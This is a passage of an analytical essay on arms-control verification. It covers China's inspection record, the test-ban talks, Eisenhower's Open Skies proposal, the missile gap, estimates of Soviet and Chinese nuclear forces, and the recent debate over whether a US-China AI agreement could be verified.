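Coe and Vaynman also give a reason to doubt that weakness is the only motive for refusing inspections. They imagine two countries. In one, civilian companies own the inspected sites and the press is free, so inspectors find little that outsiders don't already know. In the other, the army owns the sites and the government controls the press, so inspectors may learn about corruption, the state of the economy or discontent among officers. The closed country has more to lose from inspections even if both armies are equally strong. China has been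 both weak and closed, so its refusals don't show which mattered more. But if it stayed closed, it would keep some of its reasons for refusing even after it became strong.

China's record on chemical weapons fits this explanation. The State Council Information Office reported that by the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member. Of these, 508 were of civilian industrial sites. A government opposed to inspection on principle would not have accepted so many. An inspector in a chemical factory sees little that would help anyone find a missile, so these inspections posed much less risk to China than inspections of its missile bases would.

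How much inspectors need to see also depends on the physical work being banned. To check a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs, they would visit a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into warheads, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small in scale and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. China says that it supports negotiating an internationally verifiable ban on production, although in 2003 the Union of Concerned Scientists found that Chinese worries about American missile defences were holding up the treaty.

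### The test-ban negotiations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion. Negotiators worked on it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. China took part throughout, its first time in a major multilateral disarmament negotiation. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of stations that detect seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles. If a member suspects that another has tested a bomb, it can ask for inspectors to visit the site. The negotiators disagreed about what evidence a member could use to support such a request.

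The United States wanted members to be able to rely on their own NTM. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, objected in a June 1996 speech, summarised in the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996). He wanted the shared network to be the main basis for any inspection request, because the treaty's own technical staff would calibrate it and certify its data. He accepted that NTM could play a supplementary part, but said that countries' capabilities "varied greatly". Any NTM data that members used should be technical, reliable, verifiable and lawfully obtained. He flatly opposed requests that relied on "human intelligence", meaning spies and informers, and thought inspections should be a last resort.

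Sha's objection differed slightly from the argument about survivability. Every member would have an equal right to request an inspection, but only a country with good satellites and sensors of its own would often have grounds to request one without supporting evidence from the shared network. The country it accused would then have to admit inspectors. The stronger state could therefore use its sensors both to decide where to look and to justify an inspection.

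This weakens the claim that a state with good satellites has little to gain from disclosure. That state can use its satellites to decide what to ask about and where to send inspectors, while a state without them might have the same right to inspect but not know where to look.

Sha's demand for verifiable data would also have carried a risk for the United States, which might have had to reveal how good its sensors were to prove that a picture or an intercept was genuine.

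By August the chairman of the talks had produced a draft, and the United States was pressing the other delegations to accept it unchanged. Sha said that the draft's compromises served only "certain countries possessing advanced verification technologies". According to the United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), he formally proposed that an inspection should need 30 votes in the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. Pakistan also wanted a binding assurance that NTM would not include espionage, and Brazil complained that the draft lacked clear criteria for using evidence from outside the treaty's own system. The American delegate, John Holum, said that the United States would have preferred stronger rules on inspections and had compromised as far as it could.

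The two sides compromised. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an analysis from the American side, goes through the result paragraph by paragraph. A member may base its request on the shared network, on "relevant technical information" from NTM, or on both. China therefore lost its main point, because NTM evidence is enough by itself. However, the word "technical" seems to exclude a spy's report, and members may use NTM only in ways consistent with international law, including respect for sovereignty. The Americans thought the mention of sovereignty added nothing. As under the ABM Treaty, members may not interfere with one another's NTM, but they may protect sensitive sites unrelated to the test ban.

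Some states had wanted every inspection to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it, and others had wanted to require a two-thirds majority in favour, or 34 votes. The treaty requires 30, the number Sha had proposed. This is four more than a simple majority, so a country under suspicion would have a slightly better chance of keeping inspectors out, but could not do so by itself.

China signed the CTBT in September 1996. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report by Zou Yunhua, gives a Chinese account of why. Zou was a PLA senior colonel who had taken part in the delegation's meetings on inspections, according to the biographical note in Zou (1999), *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests*. She wrote that China held firm to the end on two issues, including the possible abuse of inspections, and was not entirely satisfied with the text. She said it signed because it thought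 the treaty "in general balanced" and wanted a peaceful setting for economic growth.

China spoke up for countries without advanced sensors, but it was one of the five recognised nuclear powers. It was weaker than the United States but much stronger than most countries outside the five. It held its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996, three days before Sha asked for the 30 votes. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, the five powers met every week alongside the main talks and settled important parts of the treaty's scope and verification among themselves. Iran's delegate complained that discussion of some key issues had been confined to very few states.

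The treaty is not yet in force, so the Council has never voted on an inspection, and nobody knows how the compromise would work in practice. China has at least acted in keeping with its stated preference for shared monitoring. Since December 2016, six Chinese stations have been certified as part of the worldwide network, the latest in August 2025.

### What silence can still hide

The obvious reply is that a state cannot hide what satellites already see by refusing to talk about it. Liu Gongliang, a Chinese physicist who advised his country's test-ban negotiators, came close to making this reply. He argued that governments agree to disclose once the benefits outweigh the burden of protecting "increasingly fragile secrets", in the words of the Union of Concerned Scientists. As detection technology spreads, secrets become harder to keep and less valuable, so a state should trade them for something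 while they still have value.

Liu was describing tests, which shake the ground and release radioactive gas. His reasoning also works well for missile silos, which can't move. Once a rival has photographed a silo from several angles, its owner loses very little by declaring where it is, so the Chinese argument is weak in such cases.

The argument is stronger for mobile launchers. In the table, raising the rival's chance of finding each launcher from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes the outcome, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 changes it greatly. If satellites have already brought the rival to 0.90, they do see most of what there is to see, but this is also when disclosure is most dangerous to the weaker state, because the last few facts may matter more than all the others together.

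Disclosed facts matter more the longer they stay true. A launcher's position is of little use a few days later, but the roads it can use, the garages it returns to and the way its crew reports by radio may stay the same for years. A rival could combine these details with its satellite pictures long after the disclosure.

The weaker state also doesn't know which row of the table it is in, because its rival won't say how good its sensors are. A disclosure might be harmless, or it might give the rival the last piece it needed. If a mistake could cost the weaker state its whole force, it will probably keep quiet even when disclosure would have been safe. Telling Beijing that American satellites see nearly everything is therefore unlikely to persuade it to disclose more, because if Beijing believes the claim, it will guard what is left more carefully.

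Secrecy can also harm the state that keeps it. Rivals that don't know the size of a force may plan for the largest one they can imagine and build more weapons themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought that ambiguity might help China against the United States but could be a serious liability with its Asian neighbours, who also have to guess the size of its force. The survivability argument doesn't account for these risks, so a government could accept every number in the table and still decide it was better to publish a total.

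### A stronger China

If openness favours the strong, a country should become more open as it becomes stronger. In 2010 Kardon thought he saw this happening in China. The country had shown off 52 new weapons systems at a parade the previous year and publicised a missile-defence test. The newspaper Global Times ran an editorial headed "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". Luo Yuan, who had said in 2007 that the degree of transparency should depend on the international situation, now said the Chinese people had a right to know how the government spent money on the military.

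Chinese writers disagreed about the value of the displays. Li Daguang of the National Defense University warned that "parades are not actual war" and that the weapons were still unproven. Liu Xiao wanted the PLA to be more open with ordinary citizens, who saw less of it than foreign officials and journalists did. General Pan Zhenqiang, who wrote a standard Chinese book on arms control, regarded arms control as part of the struggle between states, in which each country's attitude follows from its interests. In Pan's view, China has no permanent doctrine of secrecy and should change its position when its interests change.

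Kardon expected greater transparency as the PLA improved, but he noticed that China was showing its weapons without showing whether it could use them. China has since become much stronger, and civilian analysts have found large fields of new missile silos in satellite pictures. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* notes that the 2025 white paper was China's first statement of nuclear policy since its rapid build-up became public. The white paper still puts intentions first and leaves out the numbers. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, wrote that more detailed transparency "was never likely".

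This counts against the idea that China keeps quiet only because it is weak. Its leaders may still see China as weak compared with the United States, whose missile defences could stop some of the Chinese weapons that survived an attack. Or they may have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with the military balance, as Coe and Vaynman would expect of a closed state. If the force keeps growing, a government that was hiding weakness should eventually want to publish its numbers, while one protecting a closed system will keep refusing.

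## The argument that the more open country has already disclosed

An open country unintentionally gives its rivals a good deal of information through its newspapers, budget debates and scientific papers, and a closed one gives much less. Some people conclude that when the two agree to disclose the same things, the open country learns more that is new, because most of what it discloses was already public.

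In the earlier example of two rivals exchanging launcher counts, the weaker side gained 4.9 bits and the stronger side 1, because only the stronger side had good satellites. If the stronger side's legislature had already published figures that let anyone work out its total to within 10, the weaker side would gain only 1 bit from the exchange, the same as its rival. If those figures were public and the stronger side had no satellites, it would gain 4.9 bits and the weaker side still only 1.

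The two arguments therefore lead to opposite conclusions for a country with both excellent satellites and a free press, like the United States today. In 1955 the United States had a free press but no reconnaissance satellites, and it got its first satellite pictures in 1960.

### The Quantico panel

In May 1955 the United States, Britain and France invited the Soviet Union to a summit in Geneva. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to President Eisenhower, gathered experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia to suggest American proposals for the summit. Boulden (1990) writes in *Open Skies* that they believed the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but could lose much of its lead within five years. They also thought that no arms agreement would be worth having unless the United States could find out what the Soviet military was doing. They therefore wanted to test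 how much inspection Moscow would accept. If it refused, the United States could start spending heavily to stay ahead.

Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that each country inspect the other from the air, an idea he had heard at a meeting on arms control. The panel's report of 10 June recommended an agreement on mutual inspection that would not limit any weapons until both sides had learned how well inspection worked. It also recommended giving aircraft of every nationality the right to fly over any country for peaceful purposes.

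Some officials objected to the report. Taquey (1955) argued in *Critique of the Quantico Papers* that it was beneath the president's dignity to make proposals "which we know the enemy will reject". The panel had said that arms control depends on trust. Lieutenant Colonel Corso (1955) replied in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel* that the Communists had broken treaties in Korea and Indochina and could not be trusted.

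### Eisenhower's offer

Eisenhower was interested in the idea, but his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that the United States might propose something for the sake of the moment and regret it. The question was still open when the summit began.

On 20 July Eisenhower had breakfast in Geneva with Dulles and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955), he said that the Russians already knew exactly where American installations were, because there was no Iron Curtain on the American side. He would agree to mutual overflights and did not think the United States would lose anything by them. When Dulles wondered about war games, Eisenhower said he would just as soon let the Russians watch. As an example of what they already had, he cited the Smyth report, the US government's 1945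 account of how it built the atomic bomb. He said it included a complete map of Hanford, where the United States made plutonium, and called this "a perfect bomber's map".

That evening Dulles came to support the plan because he thought it had "drama and substance" and carried no risk for the United States. The next day Eisenhower proposed it to the conference. Each country would give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments, "from one end of our countries to the other", and let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home.

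Eisenhower (1955) said in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* that the United States had found no inspection method that would guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons, and no way to be sure what another country was spending on arms. The blueprint exchange and flights he proposed were meant to make a large surprise attack harder to prepare in secret.

The offer also had limits. A week later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Harold Stassen, the president's adviser on disarmament, asked the government to make clear that the plan did not cover the design of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower agreed that of course it did not. He was happy to confirm where things were, which American openness had already revealed, but he still wanted to keep weapon designs secret.

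### Moscow's reply

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said the proposal seemed to have real merit. But at the buffet afterwards Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower that he disagreed. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (1955). Khrushchev said the plan would do nothing for disarmament and would merely let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. Dulles (1955) gave the same account of the Soviet objection in a report to Washington that day, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*.

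Khrushchev's best-known description of the plan, "a bald espionage plot", comes from the memoir Eisenhower published in 1963. The notes from 1955 record the same objection in milder words.

Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would surely have paid many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower said that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both countries that neither was about to attack. But the Soviet leaders could not be sure that the peace would last, and an air force could use the same photographs to choose its targets.

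In August Bulganin gave a different reason for refusing. He told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that aerial photography would achieve little, because in such vast countries one could "conceal anything". By the autumn and winter Soviet officials were calling the plan a menace that would help the US Air Force identify targets, which is hard to reconcile with Bulganin's claim.

William Frye, a newspaper correspondent at the United Nations, offered a simpler explanation in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956). "It would not be an equal bargain," he wrote. The Russians could photograph 99 per cent of American territory from a hired private plane, and he was sure that they already had. The United States had only patchy pictures of the Soviet Union, because the Soviets shot down aircraft that flew far inside the border and camera balloons drifted with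 the wind. Frye also suspected that the Soviet leaders did not want photographs of their labour camps to be seen abroad. This was a guess, but it fits Coe and Vaynman's point that a closed government has more to hide than its army.

Moscow accepted some inspection in principle. In May 1955 it proposed posting foreign observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for troops massing. Eisenhower told his National Security Council that he had offered to accept the Soviet plan if Khrushchev would accept his own plan for aerial photography, and that Khrushchev "ran out". An observer at a railway junction sees only what passes through it, whereas aerial photographs can reveal a factory that nobody has declared. In the Soviet case at least, the closed country was more willing to admit foreigners to places it had chosen than to let them photograph its territory from the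 air.

The Quantico panel's test was therefore poor. A Soviet government planning a surprise attack would have refused the flights, but so would one that feared an American attack and relied on secrecy to protect its bombers.

### The spy plane

Eisenhower did not tell Khrushchev that the United States was already building an aircraft to photograph the Soviet Union without permission. He had approved the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above the reach of Soviet fighters, in November 1954. It first flew in August 1955, two weeks after the summit, and began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's official history, lists fear of a Soviet surprise attack among the reasons for seeking such an aircraft. Eisenhower gave the same reason for his offer at Geneva.

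The U-2 does not prove that the offer was insincere, because if Moscow had accepted, American aircraft could have taken the same pictures legally and at no risk to their pilots. But with the U-2, a refusal hurt the United States much less. When Frye wrote in October 1956 that American planes could not get far into the Soviet Union, the U-2 had already done so several times.

The U-2 also weakens the open-society argument. The free press had not reported on the plane, because the government had kept it secret from nearly everyone. An open country can publish the location of its bases and still hide the programme its rival most wants to know about.

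Later American officials did not agree that photographs of the United States were worth nothing. In 1955 Eisenhower thought the Russians knew where everything was, yet in 2016 General Stewart still worried about what Russia's new cameras would record. Either Stewart exaggerated, or a rival learns more from a good set of pictures than from scattered public sources.

### The sceptics on AI

Eisenhower thought the United States should offer an exchange because, as the more open country, it had little to lose. Americans who now oppose an AI agreement with China also start from their country's greater openness, but they conclude that it should refuse an agreement because only the United States would keep it.

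David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, spoke about China on Fox News in September 2026, shortly before its leader, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington. Ronald Reagan's motto for arms control with the Soviet Union was "trust, but verify", but Sacks said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He said that China had already rejected slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and that it would be foolish to "hand the whole ball game to China".

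Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument at length in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They write that American courts and officials would make companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also argue that nobody could check compliance, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing attack, and an inspector would find nothing different in the inventory. According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this last argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

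Neither Sacks nor Dodge and Hochberg fully spell out the open-society argument, which would be stronger combined with theirs. If an American company secretly broke an agreement, an employee might tell a journalist, a court might order the company to hand over documents, and Congress might hold a hearing. China could learn all this by reading the news. If a Chinese military laboratory broke the agreement, the United States would have to find out for itself. China would therefore get a restraint it could check in return for a promise the United States could not check.

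Sacks fears that the United States would slow down while China did not. That is a good reason for the United States to be wary of signing a limit it can't monitor, but a much weaker reason to refuse to exchange information. If the United States has already published most of what it would disclose, it risks little by repeating it, even if China's answers turn out to be false.

Eisenhower's offer also avoided some of this problem, because American crews would fly over the Soviet Union and check its blueprints. So he and Sacks disagree mostly about whether AI disclosures could be checked in a similar way. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing hours, trained models and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped. But they also call hardware the most visible part of the problem, and they want the United States to deny China advanced chips through strict export controls. Controls that strict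 would require the government to know roughly where the chips went, which is some of what an inspector would want to know. Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement of the present controls is leaky, which counts against their own policy as well as against a treaty.

They add that past treaties put the side that obeyed them at a disadvantage, because the United States learned less about the kinds of weapon it had agreed to regulate while a government willing to cheat learned more. They give no example. If they are right, this counts against limits on what a country may build or test, but not against an exchange of information, which would leave both sides free to continue their work.

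The open-society argument has gaps on the American side too, since American companies keep the design of most of their leading models secret. Some people in China also doubt that American rules bind American companies. Before Xi's visit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own firms. This may have been a bargaining position, but a free press can also show a rival that a government isn't enforcing its rules.

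### What the closed country would want in return

Suppose Anna prints her holiday dates in the parish newsletter, then offers to tell Ben her dates if he tells her his. He has no reason to agree, because he can already read hers and would only be giving away his own.

Eisenhower's argument at breakfast had the same weakness. If the Russians already knew nearly everything they would see from the air, they would be letting American cameras into their country in exchange for very little. An open country has less left to offer if it has already disclosed a lot. An equal exchange would favour the open country, so the closed country will probably turn it down.

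The closed country may still trade if the other side offers something besides information. According to Frye, the Soviets refused to discuss an early-warning system that included the flights until the United States agreed to limit its armed forces to 1.5 million men. In 1952 the Americans had proposed a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million, confident that the Communists would never agree. When Moscow accepted 1.5 million in May 1955, Washington backed away, because with so few men it would have had to abandon or strip its overseas bases. Frye thought the Americans had made things worse by praising the flights so highly, and compared them to a man who tells the only dealer selling a certain sports car that his wife will divorce him if he doesn't get it.

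Something similar may have happened when the United States and China held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. No source reports that China asked for chips in return for information, but that would be an obvious request. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, wants the United States to approach such diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations". The newspaper warned of a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions.

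An open government could also try to withhold information it now gives away, so that it has something to bargain with. This would be difficult, because most newspapers and scientists don't work for the government, and its own citizens would lose the information too. Or it could gather information about the closed country without that country's consent, as Eisenhower did with U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

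Even when its rival is already open, the closed country has one reason to disclose, which is that it may want its rival to believe what it says. China says it cares more about using AI in its economy than about building a machine that can match people at any intellectual task. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that many people in the American AI industry can't believe this. They wonder whether it is a cover for a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". The newspaper reported that most insiders think Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects its real intentions. If they are right, its secrecy is hurting China, because the Americans who suspect a hidden programme have one more reason to race.

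## How much satellites and intercepts have revealed about nuclear forces

In the late 1950s many Americans suspected that the Soviet Union had a large force of long-range missiles hidden in its interior. The United States could not settle the question for four years, even with some of the best sensors in the world. This casts doubt on the premise that the stronger side already sees most of what it would be told. Washington has since declassified many of its estimates, so readers can compare what its analysts believed with what they later found.

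### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. An American U-2 had photographed the test range in Kazakhstan three weeks earlier, and American radars and intercepted telemetry revealed much about the missile itself, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA-published study by Bird and Bird.

But the sensors did not show how many missiles the Soviets were putting into the field. The U-2 never photographed most of the places where they might be, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev bluffed that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Washington could not check the claim, and Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose CIA essay Bird and Bird reprint, found that a paper by the agency's analysts that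 June accepted it as fact. This belief made American estimates worse, so the information gain was negative.

In August 1960 the intelligence agencies could not positively identify any operational Soviet launch site outside the test range, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They still made forecasts, but disagreed about them. The table compares these forecasts with the estimates of September 1961 and the count two years later.

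| Who estimated, and when | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | about 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | about 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later count, October 1963 | 4, plus the test range | 105–120 (in October) |

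The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, and Bird and Bird think this influenced its estimates of Soviet missiles. But even the Army and Navy, which had no such reason to exaggerate, expected too many. One American official recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the agencies had projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while a 1960 study found one operational site.

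The first successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Analysts still needed another year to resolve the dispute, because one photograph can prove that a launch site exists, but showing that there are very few sites requires pictures of nearly everywhere they could be. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

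By September 1961, US intelligence agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet long-range missiles were most likely to be. They estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, down from 50 to 100 in June, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A memo published by the State Department called the June estimate "probably too high". The Soviets had put their first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). Even if the test range had a few more, the June estimate was roughly ten times too high.

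Better pictures improved the forecasts too, though only for a year or two ahead. A launch complex took about 18 months or more to build, so an analyst who could see the construction sites in 1961 could predict the force in 1963 quite well. Forecasts for later years depended on decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet made. In October 1963 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969, but it had more than 1,000 before the end of 1969.

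The pictures also made the agencies more confident in their existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe. The agencies had thought that mobile units fired these missiles, but the pictures showed that most or all of the units used fixed sites.

Although he was not supposed to mention the satellites, President Johnson told an audience in 1967 that their photographs had shown earlier American guesses to be far off, and that the country had been doing things it didn't need to do.

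### Counting under SALT

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced agreements in 1972 and 1979 that limited launchers, mainly because each side could count the other's by satellite. By October 1972, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, 516 launchers on submarines, and 195 heavy bombers and tankers, according to a document published by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files. These figures could still be wrong, but disagreements about launchers were by then small compared with those of 1961.

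During the first round of talks, the Soviet delegation supplied no figures for its own forces, and the Americans provided figures for both countries. The 1972 agreement froze the number of ICBM launchers without saying how many Moscow had, so American officials gave Congress their own figure of 1,618, which included silos still under construction. In a well-known story from the talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who had no need to know about them. In that account, the Americans knew more about Soviet launchers than some of the Soviet diplomats did, which strongly supports the premise that the stronger side can already see its rival's forces.

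The government had to persuade the Senate that it could verify an agreement, but it was awkward to cite the satellites as evidence because they were secret. President Carter acknowledged them in October 1978, partly to build support for the second agreement, SALT II.

SALT II came with a memorandum in which both governments listed their forces, and Moscow officially declared its own totals for the first time. In June 1979 it reported 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers, or 2,504 in all. The American total was 2,283. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, reportedly told his American counterpart, Paul Warnke, that he had just repealed 400 years of Russian history.

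Washington learned very little from the totals. American negotiators had used similar numbers for years, and their government said it would keep relying on its own national technical means rather than on Soviet figures. The exchange helped the two sides settle what they were counting. The American total of 1972 had combined heavy bombers and tankers, and some of the tankers had the same airframe as a bomber. Under SALT II the Soviets could leave 31 tankers out of the count, but had to give them visible differences showing that they could not do a bomber's job.

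Silos raised a similar problem. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, the Soviets had 120 launchers for an older missile, the SS-11, near launchers for a newer missile that carried several warheads. The launch sites looked so alike that the Americans could not reliably tell them apart in satellite photographs. Moscow eventually agreed to count them all as launchers for the newer missile. In both cases the Americans obtained Soviet agreement on how to interpret the photographs, which they could not have got from the photographs alone.

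The Americans also depended on intercepts, which were easier to lose than pictures. After the Iranian revolution in early 1979, the United States had to give up two listening posts in northern Iran that had collected telemetry from Soviet missile tests. Several senators then doubted whether it could verify the new SALT II treaty's limits on improving missiles. The Senate never approved the treaty, but Morić and Korda write that both countries observed it until 1986 without inspections, relying on satellites and on human and electronic intelligence. The Reagan administration did accuse Moscow of breaking it. One complaint was that a missile Moscow described as a modified old type was a forbidden new one.

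### Warheads

Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said in 1993 that the Soviet stockpile had peaked in 1986 at 45,000 warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, citing a New York Times report, said this was 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed. In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads* had described an independent tally of 33,000 warheads, which matches the generally accepted figure.

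Official estimates were no better. In December 1991 Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, put the Soviet arsenal at about 27,000 warheads, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* opens with a quotation from the same month in which Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, gave 25,000 to 30,000 as "a ballpark figure". According to Mikhailov, Russia still had 32,000 in May 1993, after seven years of reductions. If the stockpile had shrunk steadily, it would have held about 35,000 warheads when Gates spoke, and the CIA's estimate would have been roughly a fifth too low.

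The common estimate of Russia's highly enriched uranium was even further off. Mikhailov said that Russia had more than 1,200 tonnes, over twice that estimate. The United States had recently agreed to buy 500 tonnes, apparently believing that this was most of what Russia had.

Mikhailov's figures are also claims, and nobody outside Russia has checked them against the warheads. His ministry was selling the uranium, so he had some reason to make the supply sound large. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) put the Soviet peak at just over 40,700 warheads. Depending on which figure is right, the older estimate was 19 to 27 per cent too low. The percentage error was much smaller than in the missile gap, but the warheads the Americans missed outnumbered all the launchers in the SALT II declaration.

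Most of the uncertainty was about short-range, or tactical, weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells. In May 1994 American officials said the warheads on Russia's long-range missiles were "well accounted for", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unwanted Russian Warheads a Prize Waiting to Fall Into Wrong Hands* (1994). But they had never known how many tactical weapons Russia had. The official estimate was 19,000, while Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution said there could be as many as 43,000.

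Analysts can estimate the number of warheads on long-range missiles by counting the missiles and multiplying by the number of warheads each type has released in flight tests. They can't estimate the number of nuclear artillery shells by counting guns, because the same guns also fire conventional shells. By 1979 the CIA had identified 23 Soviet nuclear storage sites in Eastern Europe and calculated that they could hold between 2,070 and 3,970 tactical warheads, according to a study hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. That range was an estimate of the sites' capacity, not of how many warheads were stored there.

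In November 1991, after Mikhail Gorbachev had promised deep cuts in tactical weapons, American intelligence estimated in a memo that the Soviets would destroy "between 4,000 and 9,000 warheads", or more than half of the tactical stock (National Security Archive, 1991). The upper figure is more than twice the lower, which shows how little satellites had contributed to the estimate.

### Tunnels and silos in China

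Outside estimates of China's arsenal have also differed widely. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, finished a study of the tunnels where the Chinese military hides missiles. He and his students had spent three years translating Chinese military texts and reviewing television footage. Chinese state media had described a network of about 5,000 kilometres, and Karber suggested it might conceal as many as 3,000 warheads. American estimates at the time were in the low hundreds.

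The tunnels were real, but their length is weak evidence of many warheads. A country with a small second-strike force has good reason to dig far more tunnel than it can fill, because an attacker then has to guess where the missiles are. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the high warhead numbers largely to a 1995 internet post. Other critics argued that China had not produced enough plutonium for so many weapons.

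In 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads. If that estimate was right, Karber's upper figure was more than ten times too high. But the critics' best evidence was about plutonium factories, not the inside of the tunnels.

In June 2021, a decade after Karber's study, Decker Eveleth, a student working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute in California, searched commercial satellite pictures and found 119 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen. China had not announced them. It had covered the holes with large domes, which hid the work but were easy to recognise and stood about three kilometres apart in a grid. The next month Korda and his colleague Hans Kristensen reported a second field of about 110 silos near Hami, and a third field turned up in August. Altogether there were more than 300 new silos, compared with about 20 before.

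The American government had very probably seen the silos first but not released its images, since US Strategic Command commented that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along. Eveleth found the silos about 16 months after most of the digging had started, which suggests that a patient amateur with commercial satellite images would need only a year or two to notice a project of this size.

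Nobody outside China knows how many of the silos have missiles. In December 2025 the Pentagon said China had probably loaded more than 100. Earlier that year the Federation of American Scientists had estimated 30. Soon after the discoveries, Responsible Statecraft's *The dual nature of China's nuclear modernization* pointed out that China could move a small number of missiles between many silos. The United States once considered doing the same with its own missiles.

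Estimates of China's warheads are still disputed. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and said that production had slowed. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that this makes no sense. He says that going from 30 loaded silos to over 100 must have taken more than 70 extra warheads, at a time when earlier reports showed China adding about 100 a year to its whole force. But the two silo counts come from different organisations using different evidence, so the difference may not show what China did in 2025. China could also have put existing warheads on the missiles.

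Schneider also suggests that Chinese disinformation may have misled the Pentagon. He offers no direct evidence, though he is right that reliable intelligence on warhead production is very hard to get. He cites other estimates based on nuclear material, which range from enough plutonium for 860 warheads to enough material of all kinds for 3,878.

### What can be counted from above

Analysts can use satellite images to count objects that are large, distinctive and in the open for weeks or months, such as silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway. The count is reliable once the satellites have covered everywhere such objects could be, which took American analysts until the early 1960s. They can't count warheads this way because warheads are small and spend most of their lives indoors. They can often count mobile launchers at their base, but may lose track of them when they drive off.

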